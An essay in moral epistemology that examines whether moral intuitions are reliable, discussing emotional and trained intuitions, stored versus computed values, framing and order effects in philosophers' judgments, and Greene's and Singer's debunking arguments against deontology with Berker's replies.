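This reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on the false claim that everything Type 1 processing produces is a gut reaction. People quickly and automatically recognise faces and predict where a ball will land, without evaluating anything. Some moral judgments may also be automatic without being emotional. Hauser and the legal scholar John Mikhail think that people classify acts by unconscious rules, much as they recognise grammatical sentences. Kauppinen adds that an act wouldn't be wrong merely because such a rule classified it as wrong, whereas a sentence is grammatical because the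 rules of its language allow it.

Having an automatic response also differs from relying on it, a distinction Greene (2017) emphasises in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*. A person can override her horror at the thought of pushing the man off the bridge in the Footbridge case, but she can't make the horror disappear. Intuitionists similarly distinguish seemings from beliefs, although Greene is much less inclined to trust the response than they are.

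### Four features that come apart

The features of a typical gut reaction often occur together, but they don't have to. The argument is tempting because such a reaction is fast and emotional, involves no premises, and may not survive reflection.

Once someone understands the claim that "better than" is transitive, it can seem true almost immediately, without any feeling. Most people still accept it after reflection. Kauppinen thinks we can learn little about other moral intuitions from this example, because the claim is formal. Even someone who believed that nothing is right or wrong could accept it. The example therefore shows that a claim can seem true quickly and without emotion, but it doesn't show that anyone can have an unemotional intuition that torture is wrong.

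Anger can develop slowly, and thinking can strengthen it. Suppose Maria hears that a machine at work has crushed a colleague's hand. At first she is only sad, because she thinks it was an accident. Over the next month she reads the maintenance records and learns that the managers knew the safety guard was broken and twice postponed the repair to avoid stopping production. She gets angrier as she reads, and it begins to seem to her that the managers wronged her colleague.

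A fast judgment can depend on premises, as Sidgwick warned. Someone who instantly condemns a minister whose brother has won a government contract is assuming, without noticing, that the minister favoured his brother. Kauppinen says a claim may feel intuitive because of a quick, unconscious inference like this, but he does not count such cases as intuitions.

Maria would also change her mind if she learned that someone had forged the records, so a judgment's dependence on factual beliefs doesn't by itself show that it was inferred. The contract was only evidence of the minister's wrongdoing, whereas postponing the repairs was itself wrong. The managers' conduct would presumably still seem wrong to Maria if she considered it as an imaginary case, which would require no beliefs about real events. Part of the judgment about the minister may also be non-inferential, since a person doesn't have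 to infer that such favouritism is wrong.

### Emotional intuitions

Price would have said that Maria is angry because she sees that the managers acted wrongly. Several recent philosophers think her anger may be how she sees that they did. According to Bedke, Sabine Roeser holds that moral emotions are felt judgments of value that give people access to objective moral truths. Christine Tappolet also thinks we need emotions to discover facts about value, but denies that having an emotion requires making a judgment.

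Fear of flying supports Tappolet on this point. Someone may be afraid on a plane while believing it is safe. If her fear included the judgment that flying is dangerous, she would be contradicting herself, but that doesn't seem to be what is wrong with her. Kauppinen concludes that emotions involve appearances rather than beliefs. He argues, for two reasons, that certain emotions *are* moral seemings.

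According to Kauppinen, moral intuitions often have an affective tone, and they can motivate people. As a teenager, he read descriptions of torture in Holocaust literature, and the wrongness of the torture gripped him in a way that the validity of a logical rule never has. As for motivation, he believes that giving money to beggars probably does more harm than good, but when one asks him politely in the rain, it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give, and he feels moved to. Bedke cites Jonathan Dancy for a similar view.

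Kauppinen thinks only some angry reactions are moral intuitions. He resents people who drive slowly in good weather, but he doesn't expect anyone else to. When a driver cuts in front of him, he expects other people to share his disapproval, and this makes his reaction a moral one. That reaction is trustworthy only if he would still have it from an impartial point of view, after learning the facts and imagining himself in the place of everyone involved.

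An intellectualist, who thinks moral intuitions are the same kind of state as other intellectual seemings, can reply that feelings merely accompany these intuitions. Perhaps it seems to Kauppinen that he ought to give to the beggar, and he also pities him, but only the pity moves him to act. Bedke describes a further argument by the philosopher Hutton, that moral experience comes and goes with emotion. But we would also expect this if Price were right that seeing a wrong causes the feeling.

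Kauppinen's modest answer is that some moral intuitions are emotional even if others are not. He compares them with grief, in which a person experiences her grandfather's death as a loss by grieving, rather than coldly registering the loss and then adding a feeling to it. His bold answer is that an act's wrongness may be like a joke's funniness. You can believe that a joke is funny because other people laugh, but it won't strike you as funny unless it amuses you. Similarly, if an act is wrong because it merits disapproval from an impartial point of view, it can't strike you as wrong unless you disapprove of it.

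The bold answer will not persuade anyone who agrees with Price that wrongness is independent of our responses. The modest answer is more convincing, but Kauppinen struggles to account for people who feel nothing. He suggests that after reading Footbridge 468 times, he may no longer have the intuition that pushing is wrong, only an attraction to thinking so. An intellectualist would say that pushing still seems wrong to him, and it is hard to see what would favour either description. Kauppinen allows that intuitions about general principles may be intellectual and those about particular cases emotional. That would explain why most readers stay calm when they consider Ross's principles but not when they consider Footbridge.

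### Quick reactions as trained skill

An emotional reaction can also draw on a great deal of experience. Railton (2014) argues in *The affective dog and its rational tale* that the affective system learns flexibly and continually updates its evaluations. Greene retells Railton's example of a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. She has presented strong evidence but increasingly feels that she isn't reaching the jurors. She abandons her usual detached style, speaks to them with conviction, and wins. She could not at first have explained what was wrong, but her experience had taught her to sense it.

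Railton interprets the reaction to Julie and Mark similarly. People who condemn them may be responding to the risk to the siblings' relationship, even if they can't explain their judgment.

The philosopher Hanno Sauer uses the phrase "educated intuitions" for automatic moral judgments that earlier reasoning helped form. For example, a woman might wince at jokes about disabled people because a friend once explained why such jokes are cruel. On Sauer's view, her reaction can be rational even though she doesn't stop to reason, because reasons shaped it and could still correct it.

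But training can also go wrong. A nurse who learns to recognise sick infants finds out whether she was right by seeing whether their temperature falls with treatment. Kauppinen thinks that morality lacks this kind of feedback. If he wrongly breaks a promise to a student because he wants to rest, no sign comparable to a worsening fever follows. This is a little too strong, since the student may complain, but a complaint shows that the student is unhappy, not that Kauppinen acted wrongly, and people whose friends share their moral mistakes may never hear one. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes the related argument that philosophers still need to give reasons for trusting their intuitions even if sophisticated learning produced them.

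Greene agrees with Railton that learned reactions can be intelligent, but he thinks they are reliable only if people have learned from representative cases, with feedback that matches what they value. For example, someone who has learned to fish in the Caribbean may not be prepared for ice fishing in Manitoba.

### Stored and computed values

A distinction from machine learning makes Greene's concern more precise. Cushman (2013) and Molly Crockett, both psychologists, independently applied it to moral judgment:

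- In *model-free* learning, an agent stores a value for each action in a given situation, based on past rewards and punishments. It does not represent which outcomes made the action good or bad.
- In *model-based* learning, an agent learns what causes what, and computes the value of an action from the outcomes it expects.

Using a stored value takes little computation, but the value can go out of date. Experimenters have trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then fed them until they lost interest in food and put them back with the lever. Under some conditions, the rats start pressing again. Their stored value for pressing is still high, although they no longer want the food.

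The same thing could happen with a moral reaction. Suppose that as a child, Leo told teachers when his classmates broke rules, and the other children shunned him for it. Let *Q* be the value he stores for reporting someone, *r* the reward he gets, and *α* the fraction by which each experience moves *Q* towards *r*. A standard rule for updating it is:

> new *Q* = *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*)

If *Q* starts at 0, *α* is 0.5 and each shunning counts as −10, *Q* falls to −5, −7.5 and −8.75 over three reports, while the stored value of keeping quiet is 0.

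Leo now repairs aircraft, and his colleagues are grateful when someone reports a mistake, because reports prevent accidents. If he computes the value of reporting from these outcomes, he gets, say, +4. But reporting a colleague still feels disloyal, because its stored value is −8.75. Two reports, each with a reward of +4, would raise the stored value to about −2.4 and then 0.8, making reporting feel better than silence. But as long as he follows the feeling, he makes no reports and can't correct the stored value.

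On this account, people recoil from the push in Footbridge because violence has a negative stored value, and they favour saving the five when they compute the outcomes. Cushman describes a study in which people performed pretend violence, such as shooting someone with a fake gun. Their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar harmless movements, and this constriction is a sign of aversion. They expected no injury, and they could have imagined one just as easily while watching, so the aversion seems to come from performing the action.

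Other studies connect this aversion with moral judgment. People who said they would be more upset by stabbing a fellow actor with a fake knife tended to reject sacrifices in moral dilemmas more, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. How upset they would be by seeing a footballer break his leg predicted their answers weakly or not at all. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* reports a more direct test, in which people who relied more on model-free learning to avoid harming others also objected more to harming one person for the sake of several (*r* = 0.37). But this was an exploratory analysis of only 36 people, with a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.62.

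People can also learn how far to trust moral rules in general. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 participants a series of dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the outcome of each choice before the next dilemma. In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52% to 68% over 13 choices when that option always turned out well, and fell from 56% to 44% when following the rule always turned out well. The researchers' models suggest that many participants learned about the two ways of deciding, not just about particular actions. A person's confidence in a rule may therefore partly reflect how things turned out when she followed it.

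The distinction between stored and computed values is not the same as the one between emotion and reason. Cushman points out that knowing five is more than one only motivates people who care about saving lives. A stored aversion to violence also requires some information processing, because the person has to recognise an act as violent. The distinction doesn't exactly match the one between fast and slow thinking either. Greene allows that some quick moral intuitions may come from unconscious models of cause and effect, though he expects these to be inflexible too.

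Stored values also complicate a test that intuitionists use. The woman considering promises imagined that her friend had forgotten the promise and would never find out, and it still seemed to count for something. A stored aversion to breaking promises could give her this impression even if promises don't matter apart from their results, because the aversion would remain after she had imagined the bad results away. She could also ask whether the promise would still seem to count if her friend had released her from it. If it didn't, that would be some evidence that she was responding to the promise itself, although a well-trained habit might produce the same response.

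Leo's feeling that reporting is disloyal and the wince at a cruel joke are both fast and emotional, and neither involves conscious reasoning, but only the wince is likely to seem justified on reflection.

| Judgment | Speed | Feeling | Inferred from premises? | Survives reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Better than" is transitive | Fast, once understood | None | No | Usually |
| Maria's judgment that the managers acted wrongly | Slow | Strong | No, given the facts | Yes |
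| The snap judgment that the minister acted wrongly | Fast | Little | Yes, unconsciously | Not if he didn't favour his brother |
| The wince at a cruel joke | Fast | Strong | Not any more | Yes |
| Leo's sense that reporting is disloyal | Fast | Strong | No | No, though the feeling may remain |

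## Whether reflection removes framing and order effects

If a rational intuition comes from understanding a case, it should not depend on how someone presents it. Flipping the switch kills one person and saves five whether the question mentions the killing or the saving. Psychologists call a change in judgment caused by switching between equivalent wordings a *framing effect*, and a change caused by the order of questions an *order effect*. Careful reflection, which Sidgwick required, should reduce both.

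### Effects on lay people

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half the participants dilemmas phrased in terms of killing and the other half the same dilemmas phrased in terms of saving. According to Bedke, participants on average disagreed slightly with throwing the switch if they read that it would result in one death, and agreed slightly if they read that it would save five people. Other participants judged three trolley-type cases, all phrased as saving, in one order or the reverse, and approved of an action more strongly when it came first than when it came last.

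The best-known framing effect comes from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% preferred the certain programme. Only 22% preferred it when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

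*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this kind, with 49,564 participants in total. In studies that gave each wording to a different group, the groups' judgments differed by half a standard deviation on average (*d* = 0.50). Correcting for publication bias reduced the difference to 0.22. The effect is real but probably smaller than the famous example suggests. Most of the results also came from the disease problem or close variants of it, so they are weaker evidence about other moral questions.

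### Effects on philosophers

Some philosophers answer with the *expertise defence*, which holds that lay people's mistakes don't discredit experts, because experts have more practice at judging imaginary cases. The Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) points out that this defence is fairly easy to test, because researchers can give philosophers the same questions they give lay people.

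Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested order effects with three kinds of case: harm as a means versus harm as a side effect, acts versus omissions, and moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is worse than one who gets home safely. Order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the two comparison groups. It also influenced which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. When the side-effect cases came first, 62% said that killing someone as a means is worse than killing as a side effect, compared with 46% when the other cases came first. Some of them may have chosen a principle to fit the verdicts they had just given.

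In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), the same researchers then tried to make the effects disappear. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated Switch and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was either a version of Footbridge or one in which pulling a lever drops a person into the path of the runaway boxcar. Participants also answered two problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, one in each wording.

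The researchers told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first trolley case compared with 49.

| Judgment | Share in one version | Share in the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing and switching are morally equal (everyone) | 24%, Switch first | 45%, push first | 21 points |
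| Dropping and switching are morally equal (everyone) | 46%, Switch first | 70%, drop first | 24 points |
| Prefers the gamble (philosophers) | 32%, "saved" | 79%, "die" | 47 points |
| Prefers the gamble (other academics) | 43%, "saved" | 83%, "die" | 40 points |

Instructions to reflect made people less likely to rate the two trolley cases equally, but did not detectably reduce the influence of order or wording. Philosophers were no more resistant to these effects than other academics, and neither familiarity with the problems nor a previously stable opinion helped. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the trolley cases equally rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second. There were only 99 of these professors, so this does not show that specialists are *more* susceptible.

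David Mandel questions whether the answers to the disease problem are mistakes. He suggests that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it reasonable to prefer the certain programme. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in both problems. Instead, people's preferences moved closer to an even split in the second problem, which followed one with the opposite wording.

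The experiment is good evidence that a minute or two of reflection does not remove these effects. It is weaker evidence about the kind of reflection Ross or Rawls had in mind, which may take days and include discussion with other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to think that enough expertise would help. They would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote classic papers on the trolley problem, to change her view because of the order of the questions. In this experiment, unlike in their earlier work, order made almost no difference to whether philosophers accepted the principle about means and side effects (59% and 62%).

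Evidence of another bias in philosophers, the *actor-observer effect*, is less secure. This effect is a difference between people's judgments about themselves and their judgments about somebody else. In 2013, Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich tested it with a case in which either "you" or "Jim" can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 19% said that "you" were obligated to shoot and 53% said that "Jim" was. Philosophers showed the opposite pattern, with 36% for "you" and 9% for "Jim". Bedke lists two later studies as failed replications, one by Tobia, Chapman and Stich and one by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, however, describe the first of these as a successful replication.

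Horvath and Wiegmann (2022) tested expert ethicists and lay people for five biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, though in some cases they did slightly better than lay people. Expertise may therefore give some protection, but not enough for philosophers to ignore the problem.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses these effects to argue against intuitionism. His argument runs as follows:

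1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions are not justified without support from inference.
2. If framing affects moral intuitions, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that it does.
5. Therefore, moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without support from inference.

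He counts order effects as framing effects. He also thinks the studies give us reason to suspect moral intuitions in general. A person can't tell just by having an intuition whether framing has affected it, so she needs independent confirmation of each one. If he is right, anyone who knows about the evidence can have justified moral beliefs only by inference.

### How often verdicts change

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts the first premise but finds the second too strong. Few epistemologists think justification requires perfect reliability, since eyesight would fail that standard, so Sinnott-Armstrong has to show that framing changes people's verdicts often enough to matter.

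Demaree-Cotton estimates how often framing changes people's moral judgments by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man lies about a defect in the car he is selling. When participants first read about a stranger buying the car, 88% judged that lying to a friend was worse. When they first read about a friend buying it, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton infers that 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order. The average across the studies she reviews is about 20%, leaving out results where framing had no significant effect. She thinks that if 80% of judgments stay the same, that is probably enough to give them some initial, defeasible justification.

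This method gives only the minimum share of people affected, because order may influence people in opposite directions. Suppose 54% of people would judge the lie to a friend worse in either order, 34% only when the stranger came first, and 12% only when the friend came first. The totals would still be 88% with the stranger first and 66% with the friend first, but 46% of people would change their answer. McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, also criticise her for treating a difference between groups as the chance that framing determines a given person's judgment.

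Someone who changes her answer is wrong in only one of the two orders, so even if 46% of answers changed, framing would not make 46% of judgments wrong. If both orders were equally common, order would cause errors in 11% to 23% of judgments, compared with the 45% that Sinnott-Armstrong gives as an example of an unacceptable chance of error. But the 11% to 23% range includes only errors due to one frame, and a person who gives the same answer in both orders may be wrong both times.

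How much error is acceptable also depends on what is at stake. A one-in-ten chance of error may be tolerable in a seminar but is serious when a manager is deciding whether an employee deserves to be dismissed. McDonald, Yin and colleagues argue in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019) that framing effects would be a problem even if they changed only a minority of judgments.

Bedke adds that many studies measure how strongly people approve of something, and a change in strength need not reverse a verdict. This is a good answer for Footbridge. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study, its average rating was 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second, both on the bad side of the scale. However, the average for Switch went from 3.2 to 4.2, crossing the neutral point at 4.

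Framing may also affect firmer convictions less. Russ Shafer-Landau thinks no change of wording would shake his belief that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. He is very likely right, but philosophers of every school accept that belief, so it does not help them choose between theories. They often rely on harder cases like Switch to do that, and order effects are well established in Switch.

### What is left for intuitionists

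Ross has a more specific defence, since he claimed self-evidence only for considerations, not for overall verdicts. Someone who has just condemned the push may give the death in Switch more weight than she otherwise would, but she may still see that it counts against flipping the switch, whichever case she considers first.

In *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (2018), James Andow tested whether judgments about what is morally relevant are more stable than verdicts about what to do. He examined order effects already known from other moral judgments, including the tendency to rate Switch as less permissible after Footbridge. He thought his results left the burden of proof on those who say that framing seriously distorts judgments of relevance, though he did not claim that they vindicated intuitionism. This is encouraging for Ross, but people could not work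 out how to weigh a promise against a greater good from stable judgments about what matters alone. They would still need to trust their less stable verdicts or find another way to decide.

Nathan Ballantyne and Joshua Thurow question whether checking an intuition makes its justification inferential. Suppose a wall looks red to someone, and she then hears that the room may have red lighting. She checks the bulbs and finds they are white. She is again justified in believing the wall is red, and her justification still comes from how the wall looks, not from an inference about the bulbs. The check only removed a reason to distrust that appearance. Similarly, someone who establishes that framing has not distorted her intuition may recover the justification it originally gave her.

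This seems right, and it means that an intuition can need checking without being justified only by inference. But the intuitionist still has to check her intuitions, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest that thinking about other descriptions of a case is not enough. She might write down her verdict before reading related cases, or ask people who read the cases in a different order.

### Whether the experiments measured intuitions

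Intuitionists can also object that these experiments did not measure intuitions. Bedke, who cites Bengson on this difficulty, notes that Petrinovich and O'Neill asked whether people approved of an action, not whether it seemed permissible. Using a different moral word probably would not change the results much, since O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, found only small differences between asking whether acts were "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". But people answer all four questions with a judgment, which can differ from how things seem to them. McDonald and colleagues accept that the studies they combined cannot separate the two.

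The difference could explain some of the results. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice that Switch also involves killing one person to save five, and condemn it too to be consistent. If flipping the switch still seems permissible to her, order has changed her judgment but not her intuition.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but the intuitionist needs evidence for it. Her view would be untestable if she counted only stable responses as intuitions. She would also need to explain why philosophers' published verdicts on these cases express intuitions when their answers to questionnaires do not.

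A fair test would specify what counts as an intuition before anyone looked at the effects of wording or order. Participants would show that they understood a claim by applying it to new cases and recognising where it doesn't apply. They would then reflect for several days and answer separately whether the claim seems true when they consider it and whether they believe it. Each person would judge both versions of a case, several weeks apart, with half of the participants starting with each version. The claims would include overall verdicts and the considerations on Ross's list.

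Intuitionists should predict that reports of how things seem will change less than ordinary judgments, at least among people who understand the claims. If these reports changed just as much, Sinnott-Armstrong's argument would apply to rational intuitions as well as to survey answers. If they stayed the same while people's beliefs changed, the existing experiments would be much weaker evidence against intuitionism.

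Participants might misunderstand the question about how things seem and just report what they believe. Researchers could check whether participants can report that something seems true even though they don't believe it, as with Stratton-Lake's impression that there are more natural numbers than even numbers. Some people may not have that impression, so researchers would need several such examples before deciding whose reports to use.

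## Whether the source of a moral judgment affects its justification

The order of two questions is not evidence about whether flipping the switch is permissible. Someone who learns that the order produced her verdict therefore has a reason to doubt it, even without a new argument against it. Peter Singer and Joshua Greene think that facts about emotion and evolution give a similar reason to doubt deontological judgments. But every belief has a cause, so they need to explain why these causes in particular give a reason for doubt.

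### How a cause can undercut a belief

Suppose Nadia sees a station clock showing ten past three and believes it. A porter then tells her that the clock stopped last week. She has learned nothing about what time it is, and it may still be ten past three. But the clock would have shown ten past three whatever the time was, so it no longer supports her belief.

The porter's information is an *undercutting defeater*, a reason to think that someone's grounds for a belief do not support it. If Nadia had instead seen an accurate watch showing twenty to four, she would have had a *rebutting defeater*, a reason to think that the belief is false. Debunking arguments are usually meant to undercut. A successful one against the judgment that pushing the man in Footbridge is wrong would not show that pushing him is permissible.

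A causal explanation of a belief does not always undercut it. If the clock had been working, describing its springs and gears would have explained the time it showed without discrediting it. The porter's news would also make no difference if Nadia had already checked her phone, because her belief would no longer rest on the clock. A mathematician might first believe a theorem because of a dream and later prove it. A debunker therefore has to identify what a belief rests on now, which may not be what first produced it.

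The test of what someone would have believed "whatever the time was" is harder to apply to basic moral truths, because many intuitionists think these truths could not have been otherwise. On their view, it is unclear what it would mean to ask what people would believe if promises did not matter. Bedke lists other claims a debunker could make, such as that a moral belief is unlikely to be true, or that the moral facts do not help to explain why people hold it. Philosophers still disagree about which of these claims, if any, would remove a belief's justification.

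### The case against deontological judgments

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, quotes a 2005 article in which Singer argues that our reaction to Footbridge comes from the conditions our ancestors lived in. They lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, and they developed immediate emotional responses to this kind of violence. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether someone kills by a method that was possible a million years ago or one that became possible two hundred years ago.

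Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (2008), starts with a nonmoral example. Your friend Alice goes on many dates and afterwards explains why she liked or disliked each person, citing traits such as wit, kindness and self-absorption. Then you notice that she has liked everyone over six foot four and nobody shorter. You can reasonably suspect that her explanations are rationalisations without examining each one.

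Greene thinks deontological philosophers are in a similar position. Judith Jarvis Thomson and Frances Kamm have developed complicated theories of rights on which it is permissible to sacrifice one person in Switch but not in Footbridge. People also have a strong negative emotional response to Footbridge but not to Switch. Kant could have explained this match by supposing that God gave us emotions that fit the moral law. Greene thinks modern deontologists need another explanation, most likely that their theories rationalise their feelings.

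*Is Deontology a Moral Confabulation?* replies that there is nothing wrong with organising intuitive responses into a theory unless the responses are unreliable. *Is Deontology a Moral Confabulation?* is right about this, since a physicist's theory is no worse for having been built to fit her observations. Greene therefore needs a separate argument that deontological intuitions are unreliable. Put together, his reasons and Singer's come to roughly this:

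1. People judge that it is wrong to push the man because of an emotional reaction to close-range, personal violence.
2. They have this reaction because of the conditions in which humans evolved.
3. Whether an act of killing is close-range and personal does not matter morally.
4. So the judgment responds to something morally irrelevant and is unlikely to track the moral truth.
5. Consequentialist judgments come from reasoning about outcomes and do not have this fault.
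6. So when the two conflict, we should trust the consequentialist judgment.

This version mentions emotion, evolution and moral irrelevance, and it is not obvious which of them makes it persuasive, so Berker separates four arguments.

### Emotion, heuristics and evolution

The simplest argument is that deontological intuitions come from emotion and consequentialist ones from reasoning, so only the consequentialist ones should count. Berker objects that this just assumes emotion is a poor guide. Some philosophers, such as Roeser and Tappolet, think emotions help us discover what matters. Greene, moreover, suspects that weighing harms and benefits is itself emotional. He thinks deontological judgment involves a different kind of emotion, which acts like an alarm and produces commands such as "Don't do it!" But for this difference to support the argument, someone would still have to show that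 the alarm-like emotions are less reliable than those involved in weighing harms and benefits.

Another argument is that emotional processes often rely on *heuristics*, mental shortcuts that use only a little of the available information. These shortcuts lead to errors outside ethics, so perhaps they do in ethics too. Berker replies that when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky identified errors in people's reasoning about probability, they already knew the right answers, whereas people disagree about what the right answers are in ethics. Some shortcuts are also perfectly reliable. For example, you can tell whether a number is divisible by three by checking whether the sum of its digits is. And since nobody calculates every consequence of an act, consequentialist judgments probably depend on shortcuts as well.

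The argument from evolution is that deontological reactions are adapted to an environment that no longer exists. Greene's most persuasive example is punishment. He thinks natural selection gave people a desire to punish wrongdoers for its own sake because punishing tended to keep others cooperative. People would have this desire whether or not wrongdoers deserved to suffer, so it would be a coincidence if wrongdoers did deserve it. Greene does not conclude that all behavior natural selection did not favor is a mistake, and he has no objection to contraception or to loving adopted children.

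Berker answers that consequentialist intuitions presumably have an evolutionary history too. So do our abilities in mathematics and science, on which the debunker relies. An evolutionary origin is therefore not enough to discredit a judgment. The debunker has to show that this particular origin had nothing to do with whether the judgment was true, and that consequentialist judgments have a better origin.

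### Morally irrelevant factors

Berker considers the remaining argument the best of the four:

1. The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to whatever makes a dilemma personal.
2. Whatever makes a dilemma personal is morally irrelevant.
3. So this processing responds to morally irrelevant factors.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, carry no weight.

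Berker points out that the argument would be just as strong if we deleted the word "emotional", if the reaction had not evolved, or if a single brain system produced both kinds of judgment. It depends on a claim about which factor people respond to and a claim that this factor is morally irrelevant. Greene and Singer accept that the claim about irrelevance is a moral judgment, which they reached by reflection and not by experiment. Berker concludes that they don't need the brain scans if they rely on this judgment, and that without it they have only one of the weaker arguments.

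Berker also doubts that deontological judgments respond to whether a harm is "personal". In a case of Kamm's, a trolley is heading for five people seated on a giant revolving tray. You can push the tray around to move them out of the way, but it will crush a bystander. This meets the criteria for personal harm that Greene used in his first study, yet Kamm thinks pushing the tray is permissible. Greene has since admitted that those criteria were wrong. Berker thinks that once someone identifies the factor these judgments do respond to, it may no longer seem morally irrelevant.

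The argument also covers fewer judgments than its conclusion suggests. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, cite the philosopher Richard Dean's list of deontological judgments that probably don't depend on unreliable emotional processing, including those about keeping promises and not shoplifting. Debunking the verdict on Footbridge would not affect Ross's claim that a promise is a reason to act.

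Finally, a deontologist can make the same kind of accusation against consequentialists. She might say that their judgments ignore the separateness of persons, the idea that a benefit to one person does not make up for a loss to another. Greene would deny that this is a fault, but his denial would be another moral judgment. Berker thinks the two sides would then be having the same argument they had before the brain-imaging studies.

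### What experiments can add

Berker shows that brain scans contribute very little to this argument, but other experiments may contribute more, because people often can't tell by reflection what influences their judgments. Alice did not know that she was responding to height, and most participants in Hauser and colleagues' study could not state the principle that fitted their answers.

In 2009, Greene and others studied versions of Footbridge to learn why the push seems worse. They concluded that people object most when the agent intends the harm and uses *personal force*, meaning that the agent's own muscles produce the force that strikes the victim. Almost nobody thinks that the use of muscles matters in itself, and Berker agrees that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance. If personal force changes people's verdicts, they have a reason to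 distrust those verdicts, but that reason depends on both the finding and the judgment that personal force is morally irrelevant.

Berker has doubts about the 2009 study, partly because participants who did not fully believe that the push would save the five were more likely to call it wrong. Some may therefore have been objecting to the risk of killing a man without saving anyone. He also notes that the study did not test whether people object just as strongly to forcing the man off the bridge with threats. These are good objections, but further experiments could settle them, which suggests that reflection alone cannot tell us what drives people's moral judgments.

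Even if the finding is correct, it does not favour consequentialism. As Dale and Gawronski explain, it implies only that something is wrong with how people judge the pair of cases. Their reaction to the push may be too strong, or their reaction to the switch may be too weak, and Greene accepts both possibilities. Thomson changed her mind about Switch in 2008 and argued that it is wrong for a bystander to turn the trolley. Someone who wants to treat the two cases alike could follow her instead of approving of the push. *Some Socratic Modesty* makes the related objection that we must already have moral knowledge to decide which verdict is mistaken.

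*On Greene’s Neuroscientific Challenge To Deontological Ethics* offers deontologists another reply, that Greene's evidence undermines only "practical" intuitions, not "theoretical" ones. If practical intuitions are verdicts about what to do in a particular case, this reply resembles Ross's defence against framing effects. It would not help a philosopher who, like Kamm, tests principles mainly against verdicts on cases.

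### Unfamiliar problems

Greene (2014) makes another argument in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, which does not require him to decide which factors are morally relevant. He compares the mind to a camera. Automatic settings work well for common scenes, but manual settings are better for unusual ones. Our automatic moral responses can draw on information from genes, culture and personal experience. If none of these has given us adequate experience of a problem, it would be a "cognitive miracle" for our automatic response to be reliable. Greene calls such problems unfamiliar and thinks that, when we face them, we should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning. His examples include climate change, terrorism and global poverty.

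This is how he gets from that principle to a conclusion about consequentialism, in a simplified version of Dale and Gawronski's reconstruction:

1. On unfamiliar problems, we should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic responses.
2. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar.
3. Automatic emotional responses produce deontological judgments, and conscious reasoning produces consequentialist ones.
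4. So on many important moral problems, we should trust consequentialist judgments more.

The principle in step 1 is plausible, and Greene points out that it assumes nothing about what is morally good or bad. He accepts that, if the principle is correct, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex may sometimes make better decisions than healthy people. Berker had objected to Greene's earlier work on the grounds that many of these patients make disastrous choices in their own lives. But choices about friends and money mostly involve familiar problems, and Greene thinks emotional responses are useful for those.

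It is harder to say which problems are unfamiliar. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, asks what the term means and whether moral problems can be unfamiliar at all. A problem can be new without being unfamiliar in Greene's sense, because earlier experience may be adequate for it. Climate change, for example, is a new problem that involves the old one of people harming others for their own convenience. To know whether our experience is adequate, we would need to know what our automatic responses have learned and how well that learning applies to the new case.

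Greene thinks that when two people agree on the facts but disagree about what to do, they probably have conflicting intuitions, at least one of which must be wrong. He suggests that both be cautious unless they can find out which one is wrong. This is sensible advice, but people who rely on reasoning also disagree, as Sidgwick and Ross did.

Step 3 has the least support. Hurrying people makes very little difference to how often they give deontological answers, and Ng, Luke and Gawronski found that thinking about reasons made people *more* sensitive to moral norms. Dale and Gawronski reject the step because of findings from the CNI model. Without step 3, Greene's argument supports only thinking carefully about new problems, which Ross could accept.

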